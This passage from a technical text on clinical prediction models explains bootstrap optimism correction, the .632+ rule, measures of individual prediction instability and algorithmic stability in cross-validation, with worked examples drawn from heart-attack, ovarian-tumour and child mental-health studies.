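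### Repeated cases in the training data

Bootstrap samples also contain copies of patients, which real samples do not. An ordinary logistic regression treats two copies of a patient as one patient with double weight, but other procedures can count copies as independent evidence. For example, a decision tree may require at least five cases in each final group so that no single patient determines a prediction, but three copies of one patient make up more than half of a group of five.

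Tuning can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the fitting procedure chooses a setting by ten-fold cross-validation, and the analyst repeats this step inside each bootstrap sample. A case in a held-out fold has about a 1 − e^(−0.9) = 59% chance of having a copy in the other nine folds. With random labels, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier would get those cases right and half of the rest, so its accuracy would appear to be 80%. Tuning would then favour settings that let the classifier memorise training cases, even if it would have rejected those settings on the original data. The out-of-bag score would describe a procedure that overfits more than the one behind the final model. As when bootstrapping cross-validation, the analyst can prevent this by keeping all copies of a case in the same fold.

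Iba and colleagues found that the choice of tuning method affects the estimates in small samples. When they tuned penalised regressions inside the bootstrap samples by leave-one-out instead of ten-fold cross-validation, the typical error of the .632+ estimate fell, while that of optimism correction rose. They attribute the trouble with ten folds to unstable tuning in small samples. Leave-one-out doesn't remove the problem of copies, because a copy of the held-out case remains in the rest of the bootstrap sample about 63% of the time.

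### When optimism correction works

Optimism correction works well for regression models with few predictors relative to the number of events. Such a model can't memorise individual patients, so including a patient in the training data improves the prediction for that patient only slightly.

Iba and colleagues applied three of the methods to 2,188 heart-attack patients, 6.2% of whom died within thirty days. A logistic regression with eight predictors had a training AUC of 0.819, and one with 17 predictors had 0.832. All three methods gave both models a corrected AUC of 0.810 or 0.811, so the nine additional predictors had improved only the training AUC.

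They then simulated 80 scenarios based on these patients, varying the number of predictors, the event rate and the number of events per predictor. They compared each estimate with the fitted model's AUC on 500,000 new cases. With at least ten events per predictor, all three methods generally worked well. With three or five events per predictor, an event rate of 50% and eight predictors, optimism correction and the .632 rule gave AUCs that were 0.03 to 0.04 too high. The .632+ rule was less biased but not always more accurate. For penalised regressions in these scenarios, its typical error was 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two.

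At an event rate of 6.25%, the biases with three events per predictor were much smaller, about 0.01 upwards for optimism correction and the .632 rule and at most 0.02 downwards for the .632+ rule. However, the samples were also larger at this event rate, so the smaller biases don't show that rare events make the correction easier. With eight predictors, three events per predictor means 24 events, which requires 48 cases if half are events but 384 if 6.25% are.

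Bootstrap correction also did well on other clinical data. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (Smith, Seaman and colleagues, 2014) tested several methods on British records of Down syndrome screening and pregnancy. Bootstrap correction and repeated cross-validation gave unbiased estimates of the AUC, with similar absolute errors. Single splits, unrepeated cross-validation and leave-one-out were biased, less accurate or both.

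### Many weak predictors

Ten events per predictor may not be enough if the predictors carry little information. For example, a logistic regression with 50 useless predictors and 1,000 cases, half of them events, has a true AUC of 0.5. A first-order calculation for normally distributed predictors gives these scores.

| Model | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | its own training data | 0.63 |
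| Refitted model | its own bootstrap sample | 0.68 |
| Refitted model | the original sample | 0.59 |

The estimated optimism is 0.68 − 0.59 = 0.09, so the corrected AUC is 0.54. The correction removes most of the optimism, but useless predictors still look slightly useful. This happens because a bootstrap sample contains the accidental patterns of the original sample, plus new ones of about the same size. The refitted model learns both, and the patterns from the original sample also raise its AUC when the analyst tests it on that sample.

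Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, proved that optimism correction leaves about 29% of the optimism in the AUC in this weak-signal setting, when the ratio of predictors to cases is small but stays fixed as the sample grows. The exact limit is 1 − 1/√2, and drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't reduce it. They also calculated the correction's large-sample bias for 48 combinations of event rate, signal strength and predictors per case, with between 2 and 20 predictors per 100 cases. In ten of them, the refits would typically fail. The bootstrap sample has so few distinct cases that some weighted sum of the predictors separates events from non-events perfectly, and logistic regression then has no finite solution. In the other 38, optimism correction always overstated the AUC, by up to 0.10. Its bias for the Brier score could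 be positive or negative and was less than 5% of the true score.

The out-of-bag estimate and the .632 rule can stay biased in this setting too. Each refit has about 1.6 times as many predictors per distinct case as the original model, so when the predictors are informative, the out-of-bag estimate measures the performance of a worse model than the one the analyst will use.

Park and Lee propose a correction that needs no refits. It lowers the log-odds (the logarithm of risk/(1 − risk)) of every training event and raises that of every non-event:

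adjusted log-odds = fitted log-odds + λ × (predicted risk − outcome).

To find λ, the analyst computes d_i = risk × (1 − risk) for each case, then solves for the λ at which the average of λd_i/(1 + λd_i) equals the number of predictors divided by the number of cases. With 50 predictors, 1,000 cases and a typical d_i of 0.2, λ is about 0.26. A patient's fitted risk of 0.30 is then adjusted to 0.26 if the event happened and 0.32 if it didn't. Scores computed from these adjusted risks converge to the fitted model's true performance if the predictors are normally distributed, and in some other cases. Park and Lee also show that the correction can stay biased for some other predictor distributions, so it can't replace resampling in general.

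### The bootstrap compared with cross-validation

Efron and Tibshirani recommended the .632+ rule over cross-validation because its estimates varied less. They ran 24 experiments on several kinds of classifier, with 14 to 100 training cases and misclassification as the loss. The standard deviation of the out-of-bag error was typically 79% of that for leave-one-out cross-validation, a gain equivalent to having 60% more cases. The root mean squared error of the .632+ rule was typically 78% of that for leave-one-out cross-validation.

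The out-of-bag estimate varies less than leave-one-out cross-validation because it averages each case's loss over many models. Leave-one-out tests each case on a single model, so a small change in the data can change whether the case counts as an error. Repeated cross-validation also averages over several models, which gives part of the same reduction in variability. In the experiment where the nearest-neighbour classifier had a true error of 29%, the root mean squared error was 0.151 for leave-one-out, 0.133 for ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation and 0.122 for the out-of-bag estimate. Efron and Tibshirani expected little difference for smoother losses such as squared error.

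This advantage can be reconciled with O'Connell and Speiser's theory, which favours K-fold cross-validation over the bootstrap because K-fold uses every case equally often. Their result compares schemes that train on the same share of the data, and it covers only first-order effects, meaning those of individual cases. Nearest-neighbour classifiers in samples of 14 also have large joint effects, which depend on combinations of cases, and averaging over many refits reduces them. For a smooth model and a sample of reasonable size, the first-order result is the better guide, and an analyst who prefers the bootstrap needs enough refits to average out the uneven use of cases.

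The case for the .632+ rule over the plain out-of-bag estimate is weaker. In *AUC*, Yousef (2019) averaged the root mean squared errors over the 24 experiments and got 0.081 for the .632+ rule, 0.083 for the out-of-bag estimate and 0.101 for the .632 rule. In his own simulations with the AUC, the .632+ rule was almost unbiased, and its typical error was 9% lower than the out-of-bag estimate's.

### Standard errors from influence functions

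The refits behind the out-of-bag estimate can also supply its standard error. An influence function gives the rate at which an estimate changes when one case receives slightly more weight. Efron and Tibshirani derived it for the out-of-bag error. Let N_ib be the number of times bootstrap sample b contains case i, N̄_i the average of N_ib over the B samples, and q_b the total loss on the out-of-bag cases of sample b, divided by n. The influence of case i, divided by n, is

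D_i = [2 + 1/(n − 1)] × (E_i − out-of-bag error)/n + [sum over b of (N_ib − N̄_i) × q_b]/(number of samples without case i),

and the squared standard error is D_1² + … + D_n².

With many cases and refits, the formula simplifies to

D_i ≈ (E_i − out-of-bag error)/n + C_i,

where C_i is the covariance between the number of copies of case i in a bootstrap sample and the loss on another case that the sample leaves out, averaged over those other cases. The first term is the influence of case i through testing. C_i is its influence through training, which the naive formula omits. The standard error therefore refers to the procedure's average error.

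In one simulated data set with 20 cases and a linear classifier, the formula gave a standard error of 0.100 from 1,000 bootstrap samples, compared with a true value of 0.110 across data sets. With only the first 50 samples, it gave 0.187, so 50 samples may be enough for the performance estimate but not for its standard error.

The method requires an estimate that changes gradually as a case changes. The training error jumps instead, because a prediction flips only when the case crosses the boundary between classes. Efron and Tibshirani therefore calculate the standard error for the .632+ rule by multiplying the out-of-bag standard error by the ratio of the .632+ error to the out-of-bag error. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues build the .632+ interval in their benchmark the same way.

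To estimate the AUC, Yousef recommends taking each pair of an event and a non-event and averaging over only the bootstrap samples that omit both. If the analyst draws events and non-events separately, only about 0.368² = 14% of the samples omit a given pair, so estimating the AUC takes more refits than estimating the error rate. Yousef reports that influence functions then estimate the variance with almost no bias.

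Influence-function estimates of the standard error work less well for cross-validation than for the bootstrap. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) derived an influence-function formula for repeated cross-validation and tested it with 10 to 60 cases per class. The formula underestimated the standard error, and simple formulas that ignore the correlation between folds did better. The paper attributes the underestimation to a lack of smoothness in the cross-validation estimator, which averages each case over fewer distinct training sets than the bootstrap does.

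### Intervals after optimism correction

There are two common ways to compute an interval for an optimism-corrected score. The two-stage bootstrap repeats the whole correction inside each bootstrap sample and takes percentiles of the corrected scores. The location-shifted bootstrap takes percentiles of each refitted model's score on its own bootstrap sample, then subtracts the average optimism from those percentiles. Takano and colleagues show that both methods reproduce the variation relevant to the procedure's average performance, although most users want to know the performance of the fitted model.

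One proposed interval for the fitted model needs no refits beyond the B already used to estimate optimism. The analyst subtracts each refit's optimism, rather than the average, from the training score and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B results. A more exact version recalculates the correction within each bootstrap sample, which takes about 51,000 fits with 500 outer and 100 inner samples. In simulations, the more exact version generally came closer to the intended coverage than the two common intervals for the AUC, Brier score and log loss. The simpler version performed similarly with moderate or large numbers of events per predictor, but its intervals could be too narrow with few.

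The difference is largest for the calibration slope, which is the coefficient in a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. An unpenalised logistic regression always has a slope of 1 on its own training data, so every refit has a slope of 1 on its own bootstrap sample, and the location-shifted interval has zero width. The two-stage interval has some width, but Takano and colleagues found that its coverage was far too low even in larger samples.

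The location-shifted interval can also fail for the AUC and the Brier score when there are many predictors per case. Park and Lee proved that the interval shrinks around the refitted models' average score on the original sample. In the example with 50 useless predictors, that average is about 0.59, so the interval's coverage of the true AUC of 0.5 falls to zero as the sample and the number of predictors grow together.

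## How much do predictions for one case change between refits?

The refits used to correct a score for optimism also produce a set of alternative predicted risks for every person in the data. An analyst who keeps these risks can see how much each prediction depends on the sample, with almost no extra computation.

### Measuring prediction instability with the bootstrap

Riley and Collins recommend the following procedure for a model that an analyst has just fitted to N people. The analyst

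1. uses the model to predict each person's risk, p_i;
2. draws a bootstrap sample of N people;
3. repeats the whole fitting procedure on that sample;
4. uses the refitted model to predict the risk of every person in the original data, which gives p_bi for refit b;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 refitted models.

The bootstrap samples need to be as large as the original sample because instability depends on sample size. Some steps, such as choosing the shape of an age effect by looking at graphs, are hard to repeat automatically. The analyst then has to approximate them, which may leave out some of the variation.

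A prediction instability plot has the original risk on the horizontal axis and the refitted risks on the vertical axis, so each person appears as a column of points. If every refit gave the same risks as the original model, every point would lie on the diagonal. Analysts often add two smoothed lines through the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the columns, and Riley and Collins call the range between them a 95% stability interval.

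The mean absolute prediction error, or MAPE, turns each column into a number:

MAPE for person i = (|p_1i − p_i| + … + |p_Bi − p_i|)/B.

The average over all people summarises the whole model. The word "error" is misleading here, because the formula measures the distance from the original model's prediction rather than from the true risk, which is unknown.

When a threshold turns predicted risks into yes-or-no decisions, the classification instability index is the share of refits that put a person on the other side of the threshold from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a patient a risk of 0.20, and five refits give 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.44. The patient's MAPE is 0.11. With a threshold of 0.10, the original model flags the patient and one of the five refits doesn't, so the index is 0.2.

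The calibration instability plot concerns the model as a whole. A calibration curve plots the observed event rate against predicted risk. It follows the diagonal when the two match, for example when 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 0.2 have the event. The analyst uses the original data to draw this curve for every refitted model on the same axes. The original model's curve usually looks good because the model was fitted to these data. A wide spread among the other curves suggests that the original model's predictions may be poorly calibrated for new people.

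### Heart-attack models fitted to large and small samples

Riley and Collins tried the procedure on data from 40,830 heart-attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within thirty days, and on random subsets of those data.

| Fitting procedure | Patients (deaths) | Candidate predictors | Average MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 (2,851) | 7 | 0.003 |
| Logistic regression | 300 (21) | 7 | 0.030 |
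| Logistic regression | 752 (53) | 7, plus 20 useless | 0.038 |
| Lasso | 752 (53) | 7, plus 20 useless | 0.029 |
| Lasso | 752 (53) | 7 | 0.019 |
| Random forest, trees of unlimited depth | 752 (53) | 7 | 0.047 |
| Random forest, trees of depth 3 | 752 (53) | 7 | 0.019 |
| The same, with 300 patients held out to recalibrate it | 752 (53) | 7 | 0.045 |

With 300 patients, the refits' predictions for a person with an original predicted risk of 0.5 ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. The lasso reduced the instability caused by useless predictors, but it selected different ones in different refits, and predictions for a person with an original risk of 0.3 still ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. The random forest software did not limit tree depth by default. Limiting the depth to three made the forest as stable as the lasso, but holding out 300 patients for recalibration undid most of this improvement, mainly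 because fewer patients were left to grow the trees.

The sample of 752 patients is the minimum that published criteria require for seven predictors. Those criteria are meant to limit overfitting and give a precise estimate of the overall risk, but they don't guarantee stable individual predictions. With the lasso, a patient with an original risk of 0.4 had a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.6. The average MAPE is only 0.019 because most patients have low risks that can't move far in absolute terms, but that is still about a quarter of the average risk of 0.07.

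In logistic regression, a given change in the log-odds moves a risk near 0.5 much more than a low one. Suppose a patient's log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.5 across refits. If the original risk is 0.5, the middle 95% of refitted risks runs from 0.27 to 0.73. If it is 0.05, the range is only 0.02 to 0.12, although the upper end is six times the lower one. For a decision with a threshold of 0.05 or 0.10, the second range may matter more because it includes risks on both sides of the threshold.

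Riley and colleagues compared models fitted to 40,830 patients and to 500. For an original predicted risk of 0.2, refits gave risks between 0.15 and 0.25 with the full data, but from about 0 to 0.8 with the small sample. With the small sample and a threshold of 0.1, some patients with an original risk of 0.2 had a classification instability index of 15% to 20%.

A model's mean predicted risk can vary much less between refits than its prediction for one person. Riley and Collins also drew 1,000 new samples from a simulated population in which half the people had the event, and fitted a lasso to each sample with one informative predictor and ten uninformative ones. With 100 people per sample, 95% of the models had a mean predicted risk between 0.42 and 0.58. The mean for a low-risk subgroup varied mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, while one person with a true risk of about 0.5 received predictions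 from 0.14 to 0.85. Errors in opposite directions for different people cancel in a mean, so the mean becomes stable at smaller sample sizes than individual predictions do. With 5,000 people per sample, the mean stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, but predictions for a person with a true risk of 0.5 could still be off by about 0.1.

In practice the analyst has only one sample, and bootstrapping it can understate the instability. Riley and colleagues warn of this for small and unrepresentative samples. It also happens with procedures that memorise their training cases, such as the one-nearest-neighbour classifier. If the labels are random, a classifier fitted to a new sample would give a person a different prediction half the time. But a bootstrap sample has a 63% chance of containing the neighbour that determined the original prediction, and the refit then gives the same prediction. The refit differs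 in half of the remaining 37% of cases, so the classification instability index is 18% when it should be 50%.

### New data compared with new random seeds

Miller and Blume avoided this overlap in their simulation by drawing a new training set from the population for each refit. For each model, they compared 100 such refits with 100 that changed only the seed, using the predictions for 10,000 separate people.

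They use two measures for each person. The interval width is the 97.5th percentile of the predicted risks minus the 2.5th. The decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of refits that disagree about whether the person's risk reaches the threshold. In the earlier example with five refits, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 0.4. When there are many refits and a share q of them flag the person, the flip rate is 2q(1 − q), which can't exceed 0.5. The classification instability index can exceed 0.5 because it compares each refit with the original model. If the original model flags someone whom 90% of the refits don't flag, the index is 0.9 but the flip rate is 0.18.

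The simulated data had five predictors, two of them useless, and the decision threshold was about 0.53. The table gives results for people whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5. In each cell, the first number is for refits on new training data, and the second is for refits on the same data with new seeds.

| Model | Width, 500 cases | Width, 5,000 cases | Flip rate, 500 cases | Flip rate, 5,000 cases |
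|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, deterministic fit | 0.26 / 0 | 0.08 / 0 | 0.30 / 0 | 0.10 / 0 |
| Logistic, stochastic fit | 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| Logistic with squares and products | 0.41 / 0 | 0.13 / 0 | 0.39 / 0 | 0.17 / 0 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.39 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.37 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.05 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 0.49 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.07 |

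The models' overall scores barely reflected these differences. When each refit used new data, average accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8% with 500 training cases and from 74.0% to 74.1% with 5,000.

New data changed the networks' predictions more than new seeds did, but the gap narrowed as the sample grew. Variance is roughly proportional to the squared width of the spread in predictions, so seeds caused about 8% as much variance as new data in the two-layer network with 500 cases, and about 36% as much with 5,000. Networks trained on different samples learned more similar patterns as the samples grew, but the disagreement between seeds fell much less. The effect of seeds is therefore worth checking separately in large samples, even though the total variation is smaller there.

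Seeds also mattered for logistic regression when Miller and Blume fitted it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients after each small, randomly ordered batch of cases. With 5,000 cases, new seeds changed its predictions almost as much as new data did. A logistic regression of this kind has a single best solution, and its predictions vary with the seed only because the algorithm stops before reaching that solution. An analyst can remove this variation by using a deterministic algorithm. The variation is harder to remove from a neural network, because many different solutions can fit the data about equally well.

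The number of coefficients in a model was a poor guide to how much its predictions changed between refits on new data. The logistic regression with squares and products had 21 coefficients and the one-layer network had 281, yet their predictions changed by about the same amount.

Decisions flipped mostly for people near the threshold. For the two-layer network with 500 cases, the flip rate was 0.40 at true risks of 0.4 to 0.5, 0.13 at 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.02 at 0.2 to 0.3. In the heart-attack data, where the threshold was about 0.07, the networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression. But they varied most for high-risk patients, whose predictions could change a lot without falling below the threshold.

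Changing the random seed can change many individual predictions and still leave true overall performance almost unchanged. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that networks whose seeds scored well on one test set did no better than average on a second. An analyst who tries many seeds and keeps the best one is therefore mostly selecting for luck on that test set, and the individual predictions remain as arbitrary as before.

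### Modelling choices, measurement and hospitals

Refitting a single procedure leaves out the choices another analyst might have made. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) included some of these choices when predicting whether ovarian tumours were malignant. They recorded the predictions for the same 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven throughout.

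Their preferred procedure was a logistic regression with six predictors. They combined 33 modelling variations, such as penalties, variable selection and tree-based methods, with 6 ways of defining measurements and handling missing values, and with training data from 3 hospitals, for a total of 594 scenarios. In each scenario, they fitted a model to each of 100 random training samples, giving 59,400 models for each sample size. The larger samples required synthetic patients, generated to resemble the real ones.

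The table compares the preferred procedure, refitted on 100 samples from one hospital, with all 59,400 models. Minority decisions are the share of models whose prediction for a patient falls on the less common side of a 0.1 threshold, averaged over patients.

| Training patients | Mean 95% range, new samples only | Mean 95% range, all sources | Minority decisions, new samples only | Minority decisions, all sources |
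|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, sampling had almost no effect, but the other sources still moved the average patient's predicted risk across 39% of the scale. Judged by the squared ranges, sampling accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation at 400 patients and about 1% at 10,000. A bootstrap of the preferred procedure would have detected only the variation from sampling. The mean AUC didn't reveal the disagreement either, since it was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row.

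The wider ranges include some models that few analysts would defend. At 10,000 patients, the AUC of individual models was as low as 0.83, and some models were worse than using no model to decide whom to refer for specialised surgery. Models trained on patients from Rome or Malmö were also used to predict for patients in Leuven, which is harder than predicting for new patients from the same hospital. However, all the models used the same six predictors, and letting these differ between models would have added more variation. The study's main comparison varies modelling, measurement and hospital together, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

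In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) compared modelling techniques by fitting five types of model to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six predictors. An ordinary logistic regression, a ridge logistic regression and a neural network all had an AUC of 0.84, but they gave one patient risks of 0.011, 0.028 and 0.012 respectively. The clinical threshold was 0.02. At that threshold, the ordinary logistic regression had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.31, while the network had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.75. A random forest and a support vector machine gave the same patient risks of 0.00 and 0.10. Both were poorly calibrated, so a calibration check would have given a reason to distrust them. The ordinary logistic regression and the network were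 both well calibrated overall, so a calibration check can't show which of them to believe about one person.

### Reading the range for one child

Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, used Riley and Collins's procedure on a lasso model fitted to data on 6,021 English children. The event was a high score on a questionnaire about emotional and behavioural problems at age seven, and 304 children had it. The predictors described the birth and the mother's health and circumstances. The model had 15 candidate coefficients, with about 20 events for each.

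A child with a predicted risk of 0.2 in the original model had a 95% range of 0.10 to 0.30 across 1,000 bootstrap refits, so the estimate is imprecise. Butler and colleagues defined high risk as 0.08 or more, so at least 95% of the refits would still have classified this child as high risk. For future research they suggest a threshold of 0.12, which lies inside the range, so some refits would then classify the child as below the threshold.

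Of the 750 children whom the model flagged, only 142 had a predicted risk of 0.15 or more. The other 608 were between 0.08, the threshold, and 0.15, where a refit is more likely to reverse the decision. The typical change in a child's predicted risk after a refit (the average MAPE) was 0.008, about a fifth of the median predicted risk of 0.04.

The model had an AUC of 0.66, and 94 of the 750 children it flagged had the event, a positive predictive value of 12.5%. Refitting the model didn't make its predictors more informative. The range reflects only the variation among children with complete records. Butler and colleagues left out 2,330 children who had a questionnaire score but lacked some predictors, and handling them differently could have changed the predictions.

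### Why a stability interval is not a confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval should contain a fixed true value in 95% of samples. A stability interval contains the middle 95% of the refitted models' predictions, which can all be wrong in the same way.

A prediction can vary little between refits and still be far from the true risk. Suppose a model ignores every feature and gives all patients the event rate in a sample of 10,000, which is 7%. Its prediction stays between about 0.065 and 0.075 across refits, even for a patient whose true risk is 0.4. Leaving out an interaction or using a penalty that shrinks the coefficients too far causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Penalties often reduce variation between refits by adding some bias, so a narrower interval can be further from the true risk.

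The "true risk" of one person is also hard to define. Barreñada and colleagues point to the reference class problem, which arises because a person belongs to many groups with different event rates. A 60-year-old woman has one risk among women her age and another among those with the same scan result. Adding a predictor changes the group, and therefore the risk that the model estimates. Riley and Collins avoid the term "confidence interval" for a related reason, which is that no fitted model is true.

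If an unpenalised logistic regression has the right form and there are many events per coefficient, the middle 95% of a person's bootstrap predictions is approximately a 95% confidence interval for the event rate among people with the same predictor values. This interval doesn't account for randomness in the outcome itself, since a person with a risk of exactly 0.2 may or may not have the event.

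New data allow an interval with a clearer target, the actual event rate among cases with the same predicted risk. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows a calibration curve for a breast-cancer model tested on patients not used to fit it. Among patients with a predicted five-year recurrence risk of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the actual recurrence rate was about 0.25 to 0.45. The interval excludes 0.2, so the model probably underestimated risk in this group. Refitting on the original data might not have revealed the problem. The drawback is that the interval describes the whole group, whatever each patient's individual features.

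### Should instability stop a model from being used?

In their paper on the multiverse of models, Riley and colleagues argue that doctors should doubt a model's prediction for a person if other samples would have given that person very different risks. If instability is large and no more patients can be recruited, they think continuing to develop the model may not be sensible, unless the analyst can borrow outside information or find a more stable method. In the 2025 paper, Riley and colleagues add that doctor and patient may reasonably set a model aside when its range is wide. Their example is a patient whose predicted risk from the 500-patient heart-attack model is 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. They don't recommend giving such intervals to every patient, because some people already struggle to interpret a single risk and others may become anxious.

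Barreñada and colleagues found even wider ranges but take the opposite view of deployment. They hold that a model should be used if decisions based on it improve outcomes for the population, even when an equally useful model would lead to different decisions for some individuals. Decision theory supports this view. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) write in *Decision curve analysis* that someone who must decide should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Refusing to use the model is also a decision, because the patient will then be treated according to some other rule.

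Net benefit puts this argument into numbers. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by the odds at the threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t).

For the child mental-health model at a threshold of 0.08, the net benefit is 94/6,021 − 656/6,021 × 0.087 = 0.006. This is equivalent to correctly flagging 6 children in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everyone has one of −0.032. These figures are probably a little optimistic because they come from the children used to fit the model, but they show how a model with imprecise individual risks can be better than flagging everyone or flagging nobody.

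Average performance also already includes the cost of instability. For a person with true risk p, the expected Brier loss over many training samples is

p(1 − p) + (average prediction − p)² + variance of the prediction.

If a case's true probability is 0.2 and its predictions across refits average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, instability raises the expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.17. An analyst who looks only at the score can easily miss this increase, because the randomness of the outcome accounts for the other 0.16.

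Flipped decisions also do less harm than one would expect from their number. At the threshold, the expected benefits of acting and not acting are equal, and the expected loss from choosing wrongly grows with the distance between the true risk and the threshold. Riley and colleagues (2025) describe a man who wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 0.05. The fitted model gives 0.051, but the mean over bootstrap refits is 0.047, so the decision depends on which number he uses. If his true risk is close to either number, his expected loss from choosing wrongly is small. The serious errors happen when an unstable model gives a low prediction to someone whose risk is well above the threshold, or the reverse.

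Average benefit is therefore the better basis for deciding whether to deploy a model, but this requires good evidence that the benefit exists, and a small sample can make that uncertain too. Riley and Collins check it by plotting the net benefit of every refitted model across a range of thresholds. For the model with 300 patients, all the curves were above zero at thresholds up to 0.2. Between 0.3 and 0.5, some were above zero and some below, so the instability undermines the case for using the model at all for decisions in that range.

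An average can also hide larger errors in some groups. In the lasso model with 752 patients and seven predictors, the average MAPE was 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men, a difference that Riley and Collins consider small. Predictions can be much less stable for groups with few people in the training data, and a benefit to the whole population is weak justification for giving those groups nearly arbitrary predictions. Instability matters most when a doctor presents the predicted risk as a fact about the patient, or when a further test is available. If the refits' predictions for a patient fall on both sides of the threshold, the further test may be more useful than making either decision immediately.

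### Penalising instability during fitting

The surest way to make predictions more stable is to collect more data, and simpler models or stronger penalties can also help. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, propose adding instability itself to the quantity that a neural network minimises. The analyst first fits 200 networks to bootstrap samples, then trains a final network on the original data to minimise

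log loss + λ × average of |log p_bi − log p_i|,

where p_i is the final network's prediction for person i, p_bi is the prediction of bootstrap network b, and the average runs over people and bootstrap networks. The setting λ determines how strongly the penalty pulls the final network towards the others. Because the penalty uses logarithms, a difference between 0.01 and 0.02 counts as much as one between 0.4 and 0.8.

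Matijevic and Yau measured the distance between each test patient's final prediction and the bootstrap networks' median prediction. The penalty reduced the average distance from 0.059 to 0.019 in the heart-attack data, from 0.088 to 0.057 in a study of heart disease, and from 0.092 to 0.071 in seriously ill hospital patients. The AUC hardly changed, but AUC doesn't measure whether the penalty harmed calibration.

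Part of the improvement comes from how it was measured. A sum of absolute differences is smallest at the median, so the penalty pulls each prediction towards the value that Matijevic and Yau used as their benchmark. Another training sample would also change that median. Measuring how much the penalised predictions change would require repeating the whole procedure on new samples, and 200 repetitions with 201 fits each would mean fitting 40,200 networks.

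Using the method once takes 201 fits, about as much computation as averaging the 200 bootstrap networks, and the average was closer to the median in every data set. Matijevic and Yau prefer one network because it is easier to interpret. In the heart-disease data, some of the bootstrap networks ranked blood pressure among the most important predictors and others ranked it near the bottom, so their average has no single explanation. But that disagreement is also a reason for caution about the final network, whose explanation is consistent only because it describes one network. Riley and Collins warn that explanations of an unstable model are also unstable.

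## Does a stable classifier have a reliable score?

A classifier can have an unreliable cross-validated score even if refitting it hardly changes its predictions. Stability limits how much the classifier depends on its training cases, but the score also depends on the test cases, and some classifiers are stable only because they ignore the data.

### Three definitions of stability

Algorithmic stability limits how much a fitting procedure's output or loss changes when a few training cases change. Nachum and colleagues discuss three versions that apply to K-fold cross-validation. As before, f_D is the classifier fitted to all the data and D_k is the data without fold k.

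| Notion | Quantity that must be small | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | P(f_D(X) ≠ f_D_k(X)) | Share of new cases whose predicted class changes when training omits a fold |
| Loss stability | E[abs(Err(D) − Err(D_k))] | Average change in the model's true error when training omits a fold |
| Squared loss stability | E[(K-fold test error − Err(D))²] | Average squared distance between the fold models' mean error and the final model's error |

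In the example with twelve patients, the final model and two of the three fold models flag everyone with a cough. The other fold model flags everyone with a fever, so it disagrees with the final model on the 46% of new patients who have exactly one of the two signs. The average disagreement across the three fold models is 15%. In the population assumed earlier, the cough rule misclassifies 25% of patients and the fever rule 44%, so the fold models' error rates differ from the final model's by an average of 6 percentage points. The squared difference between their mean error rate and the final model's is 0.004. These figures come from one sample, but the definitions average over all possible samples.

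Two classifiers' error rates can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. For misclassification, hypothesis stability therefore implies loss stability, which implies squared loss stability. The reverse implications fail because differences can cancel. Two models can make the same number of mistakes on different cases, and one fold model can be 5 points worse than the final model while another is 5 points better.

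Bayle and colleagues use the name "loss stability" for something else: the mean squared change in case-by-case losses that their interval theorem limits.

### What stability guarantees

Squared loss stability means that the fold models are, on average, about as good as the final one. This removes one reason for the score to miss the final model's error. Nachum and colleagues split the score's mean squared error into

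squared loss stability + (1 − 1/K) × (covariance between two fold scores) + (variance of the loss on one test case)/n + a correction,

where the correction is small if the fitted models' true errors vary little from sample to sample. A stable procedure makes the first term small, but the covariance and the noise from testing on only n cases can still be large.

Stability also justifies the central-limit interval around the K-fold test error. In general, the theorem of Bayle and colleagues requires their version of loss stability to shrink faster than 1/n, and whether it does can depend on the score as well as the procedure. In a logistic regression with a fixed set of variables, for example, replacing one of n training cases typically changes each predicted risk by an amount of order 1/n. The Brier loss on a new case changes by a similar amount, so its mean squared change is of order 1/n²,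 which is small enough. The misclassification loss changes by 1 whenever a risk crosses the threshold. This happens for a share of new cases of order 1/n, so the mean squared change is of order 1/n, which is too large.

With a fixed number of folds, such as ten, Bayle and colleagues need only a weaker condition. Models fitted to different large samples must have nearly the same loss on each new case, apart from a shift common to all cases. Logistic regression satisfies this condition for both losses.

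### A classifier that never changes

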